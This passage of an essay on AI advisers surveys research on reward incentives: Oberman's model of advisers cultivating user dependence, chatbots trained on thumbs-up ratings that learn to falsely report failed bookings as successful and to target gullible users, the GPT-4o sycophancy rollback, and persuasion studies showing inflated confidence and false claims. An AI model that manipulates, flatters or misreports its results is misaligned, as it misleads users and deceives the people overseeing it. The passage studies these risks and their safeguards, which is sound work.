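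Another participant in the 2018 discussion thought the comparison with machine learning was too pessimistic, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. Dai gave cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others, and expected the check to work less well against a powerful optimizer.

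Dai was writing partly in response to a draft of Drexler's report. In the comments on Rohin Shah's summary of the report, Dai complained that the published version gave these problems only three short paragraphs, although Drexler had called them "critically important" in a message. Shah was more hopeful and thought the services model could help. If some services make plans, others could warn users about how disruptive a new technology will be, which options a plan closes off, or what blind spots they have.

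Dai asked how anyone would build such services. There is little data on how societies respond to radically new technologies, and a narrow system would easily miss new kinds of consequences. A system general enough to foresee them would probably arrive after AI had created many of the dangers. Shah had no detailed answer and was relying on the general trend of AI systems taking on more complex tasks. He also accepted Dai's point that the most important safety services might come late, when it would be hard to restrict the simpler services people already had. Drexler's model allows for such warnings, but the exchange gives no reason to expect them in time.

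### Deception inside the plan

A client with sound values can still approve a plan without noticing what it involves, as in Dai's example of a plan to cure cancer that relies on deceiving people. Shah placed the deception "one level up", in the plan itself, and gave some practical reasons for optimism. People can ask a planner to interpret a request pragmatically instead of literally. They can also inspect the plan or check it against a model of human approval, which they can't easily do with the internal plans of an opaque agent. Shah acknowledged that people might not bother, even if checking were easy.

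Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that Drexler would give software a goal as broad as curing cancer. McCluskey read the report as saying that people would divide such a goal into narrower tasks, and that senior decision makers would probably restrict access to the strongest planners. This approach depends on fairly responsible organizations developing such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey considered this assumption plausible but one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

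Drexler wrote in the Future of Humanity Institute report that human oversight of design systems is not enough, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. He proposed using models of human disapproval to discard options with serious side effects, and having systems report possible failures and perverse consequences to regulators as well as users. The conditional objective supports these checks by removing one reason for the adviser to hide what a plan contains, but the checks still have to detect any deception.

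### Reliance that grows with use

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) considers what happens when someone consults the same adviser many times. In one example, a driver checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

Oberman's model tracks *ε*, the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

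$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Reliance *ε* fades at rate *δ* and grows at a rate that depends on *η*, which measures how strongly the message *m* encourages dependence. Growth slows as *ε* approaches 1 because the person has less independence left to lose.

The adviser in this model earns approval. It can give a plain answer, which builds no reliance, or send a "cultivating" message, which is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful and costs *c* points of approval. Approval also rises by *α* for each unit of reliance, because people who already defer to the adviser question it less and rate it higher. Cultivating is therefore an investment. If *γ* is the weight that the adviser gives to approval one round later, relative to approval now, the first cultivating message pays when

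$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

In the main example, *α* is 1, *c* is 0.1, *η* is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so the threshold for *γ* is about 0.91. According to Oberman's formulas, the best policy for an adviser with a *γ* of 0.95, which is above the threshold, is to first send 64 cultivating messages, until about 47% of the person's behavior follows the advice, and then give plain answers. With a *γ* of 0.99, the adviser would keep sending cultivating messages until about 90% of the person's behavior follows the advice.

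Now suppose developers wipe the adviser's memory after every session and reliance returns to zero. A cultivating message at the start still lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1. In a fifteen-round session, it adds only about 0.097 to later reward, so the adviser never cultivates. In a sixteen-round session, it adds about 0.102, so the adviser cultivates once. The immediate effect is tiny, with reliance rising to 1%. But the way the adviser is rewarded has not changed, so developers who tested it only in shorter sessions would miss the behavior.

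Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. One certifies that no message can shift behavior by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes this test, because the limit rises with reliance. A cap on reliance that the conversation cannot change works better, because it limits how much control the person can lose from then on. But the adviser may still have an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap, and a cap cannot undo earlier harm. In a world with one irreversible bad state, an adviser that keeps steering toward it has a better than 99% chance of reaching it within 100 rounds, even with reliance capped at 5%.

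Memory resets remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance if they come often enough, because the adviser loses that reliance before benefiting from it. Resets protect people less when those people trust the adviser from the start of each session, and they erase memory that makes the adviser useful. Neither caps nor resets restore skills that people have lost through disuse.

Drexler's adviser earns no bonus *α* for approval. This raises the threshold to 1, so an adviser that gives the future any less weight than the present never cultivates, and the switch between fifteen and sixteen rounds disappears. The switch can return if reliance raises the conditional score in some other way, for example because people who rely on the adviser carry out its plans more faithfully or report better results. Developers could prevent this by scoring each piece of advice separately, with no credit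 for later rounds.

Reliance can grow even when the adviser gains nothing from it. The driver stopped checking the directions because they were good, although Oberman assumes that plain answers build no reliance. If each good answer built as much reliance as a cultivating message does in the example, 63% of the person's behavior would follow the advice after 100 answers. The person might be no worse off while the advice stayed good, but would have less protection if it turned bad. A cap would limit this loss of protection whatever the adviser's reward, and so would frequent resets if people actually started each session afresh.

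The model leaves out people who learn from the advice and then make a different plan of their own. Oberman notes that the model's upper bounds overstate what such people lose. Drexler's clients, who choose among several options after reading about the risks, would be among these people as long as they kept comparing options.

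## What happens when advisers are trained on approval and compete for users

Drexler warned that developers who compete for demand may favor appealing advice over good advice. Chat services can now measure appeal easily by letting users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer who trains on these ratings uses neither the results objective nor the conditional one, because a thumbs-up usually records how the user feels about an answer before it has led to any results.

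### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on approval from simulated users, who were played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, but within a few rounds of the new training it did so regularly.

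In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or something else, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, like the adviser that hid the risks of plan A. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

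They also varied how many users rewarded bad advice. When only 2% did, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often rated the trained models no worse than before. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but barely changed the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

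Simulated users can't show how common such people are, but a real case followed within months. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from user ratings alone.

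User ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' feedback. Those ratings were unlikely to reveal the training's errors, because much the same measure had already shaped the training.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users later regret. But in Oberman's model of growing reliance, an adviser that gives more weight to future approval gains more by making users dependent now. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if it reflects how the advice turned out.

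### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

The quick withdrawal suggests that users punish blatant flattery, though they seem to like the ordinary kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

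Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who used the flattering version were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect.

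The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though, because the other chatbot was not neutral. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may simply have disliked being scolded, perhaps unfairly, since nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts. The experiments also measured what people said they would use, which is weaker evidence about a market than what they actually use. Still, the experiments support Drexler's worry more directly than anything available in 2019.

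Competition might also erode accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. They also trained chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The last row of the table compares two releases of GPT-4o, whose training differed in ways OpenAI has not described.

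| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not statistically clear) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Drexler expected advisers that work for acceptance to distort the facts because distortion helps win it, but these results suggest that the falsehoods are a side effect of persuasion rather than its cause. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and a chatbot pushed to make more claims gets more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to penalize false claims without making a chatbot much less convincing, but they would have to choose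 to do so, and their customers may not push them to.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with people who had strong incentives to do well, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

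Participants could barely tell how accurate their persuaders were. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Competition for clients can favor accurate advisers only if clients notice accuracy or hear about it from someone who has checked.

These chatbots were instructed to argue for a position, so they were advocates rather than advisers. Most of their effect also wore off, with the average shift produced by AI falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring for political opinions, but less so for advice about an operation or a house purchase, because the client may commit within an afternoon.

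### Persuasion that improves decisions

Research on decision aids complicates the case against persuasion. People often ignore advice that is better than their own judgment, so an adviser that pushes harder can leave them better off. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with tasks such as naming the city in a photograph or the period of a painting. Participants chose between two answers, saw advice with a stated confidence level, and could then revise their response. In the first round of data, they did so only about half the time.

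Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these revisions, then used it to find the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. If *A* is the adviser's real confidence expressed as log-odds, with its sign showing which answer it favors, the participant sees

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

When *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, the adviser shows its real confidence. Raising *β* to 1 would make it show 80% when its real confidence is 60%, and 92% when its real confidence is 80%. The recommended answer stays the same, and only the adviser's apparent confidence changes.

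The best settings overstated confidence. British participants, who had played no part in fitting the model, reached a final accuracy 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated figures than with the uninflated ones. The gain was 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

The system raises its score, the quality of the final decision, by misreporting how sure it is, which is the distortion Drexler warned of. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people and say the method is not suitable for practical use. The benefit also depends on the advice being good, and in the British tests it was right 89% of the time. Suppose clients and an adviser disagree on two-way questions, so that exactly one side is right each time, and inflated confidence makes clients switch in an extra 30% of disagreements, whoever is right. If the adviser is right in 80% of disagreements, accuracy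 on those questions rises by 18 points. If it is right in only 40%, accuracy falls by 6 points, and the client no longer has the accurate confidence report that might have warned them.

The experiment was also too short for participants to learn that the confidence figures were inflated. Clients who found out would presumably discount them, and an adviser scored on results would then gain by inflating them further. With several advisers competing for attention, one who honestly reported 60% confidence could seem incompetent.

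In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) use the results objective in a way that is easier to defend. They consider experts, such as radiologists, who reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. Advice can help only when it contradicts the expert, but contradictions take time to resolve. Their adviser learns which recommendations to make by weighing how likely the expert is to accept them, how likely the adviser is to be right where the expert is wrong, and how much the interruption would burden the expert. It gives no advice when none is worth the interruption. The researchers tested the approach on real data with simulated experts.

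In simplified form, using the earlier symbols and writing *k* for the cost of the interruption, the adviser speaks only if

$$p(m)\,(v(m) - d) > k$$

Say a correction is worth 10 more than the expert's own decision, the expert would accept it 40% of the time, and interrupting reduces the value of the outcome by 5. The adviser stays silent because the expected gain is only 4. At 60% acceptance, the expected gain is 6, so it would speak. The chance of acceptance affects which advice the expert gets, as when an adviser recommends plan B because more clients will take it. The design does not require the adviser to misstate its confidence in the advice it gives.

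An adviser that withholds advice likely to be rejected can still mislead. A radiologist may take its silence for agreement, and the most stubborn experts will get the fewest corrections. Both problems are manageable if the expert knows the rule and can ask for the withheld advice. Inflated confidence is harder to disclose, because it works only while the client takes the figure at face value. It seems better to judge a method by whether it would still work once explained to the client than by whether it uses the chance of acceptance at all.

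### Second opinions and rival advisers

Diverse advisers that don't collude, which Drexler suggested in 2023, would give clients a way to check the advice they get. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to study how much a weaker party can learn from stronger advisers it can't trust. In their setup, a chess player gets help from an Oracle that plays far better. The Oracle may be friendly or built to make the player lose, and the player knows only the odds of each. Before each move, the player commits to a choice, then sees the Oracle's suggestions and may switch to one of them.

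Miller and colleagues wanted to train all the parties by self-play and find the probability of a friendly Oracle below which the player does best to ignore it. A cutoff of 40% would be a worse sign for using untrusted advisers than a cutoff of 20%. They noted that a player with little chance of winning alone may sensibly follow an Oracle that is probably unfriendly. For example, someone choosing among *N* doors with one prize should listen to an Oracle that knows the answer if the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/*N*.

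Under the proposal, a hostile Oracle can say anything a friendly one can, so a friendly Oracle may have to suggest moves that look strong to the player instead of the strongest moves. The player's distrust gives even a well-meaning adviser a reason to choose plan B. In one variant, the player hears from both kinds of Oracle without knowing which is which, and the Oracles debate their recommendations. The friendly one can then point out the trap in the other's move, which helps if the player can follow the explanation.

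But the two Oracles in that debate have opposite aims, and most commercial advisers don't. Diversity protects clients when advisers gain by exposing each other's mistakes. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from several rival companies, yet on average they endorsed users far more than people did. If a user describes a quarrel to three of them, all three may say the other person was to blame. This can happen without collusion if the advisers have the same incentive to please.

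Competition can even make a truthful adviser start misreporting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The client starts with a guess *μ₀* and averages it with whatever recommendations arrive, weighted by trust. The adviser wants the final estimate to land on a target *r*, which may be the truth. It can predict the personal AI's answer *S_P*, but doesn't know whether the client will ask for it. The adviser's best recommendation is

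$$S_A^* = r + \frac{1}{r_A}(r - \mu_0) + \Delta\,(r - S_P)$$

Here *r_A* is the client's trust in the adviser relative to the client's own guess, and *Δ* depends on trust and on how likely the client is to consult the personal AI.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the client has already guessed it, but the personal AI will answer 120. The client trusts the adviser as much as the guess, trusts the personal AI twice as much, and consults it half the time. If the adviser truthfully answers 100, the client ends up at 100 without the personal AI and 110 with it, for an average squared error of 50. The formula gives *Δ* = 0.4, so the adviser answers 92 instead. The client then ends up at 96 without the personal AI and 108 with it, and the average squared error falls to 40. Clients who don't consult the personal AI are worse off, because the truthful answer would have left them exactly right.

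Even without a rival, the middle term makes the adviser exaggerate. If the truth is 100 and the client averages the advice with their own guess of 80, an adviser trained on the results objective says 120 so that the client will settle on 100. Under Drexler's conditional objective, the adviser would say 100 with or without a rival, since that is the best number for a client who adopts it.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants. When two AI recommendations appeared together, participants put about 35% of the weight on their own first forecast, 37% on the main adviser and 28% on the personal AI. In some rounds, the main adviser's forecast was set as far from the right answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. The average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Setting the forecasts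 this way required knowing the answers in advance. A real adviser that misjudged a correct rival as wrong would pull the client away from the right answer.

### A duty of loyalty

Second opinions do little to limit the influence of the companies that supply the advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that whoever controls the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems argue for. A company could tilt advice toward its own products, or a paying partner's, without its users noticing. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will fix flattery and suggest that regulators require audits of models' behavior before release.

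The law could go further and require advisers to put the client's interests ahead of the supplier's, as it already does for trustees and lawyers. The case for such a duty is much the same in each profession, because clients depend on expertise they can't easily check. The duty would forbid hidden sponsorship and give a developer a reason to reject a flattering model that wins user tests.

However, a duty of loyalty alone would not rule out manipulation, because an adviser could hide the risks of plan A while expecting the client to gain from it. The duty would have to include candor about risks and about the adviser's own uncertainty. Regulators would also need to detect violations, which is difficult when an adviser manipulates only a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an audit of 100 randomly chosen users would include only two of them on average, and would have a 13% chance of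 including none.
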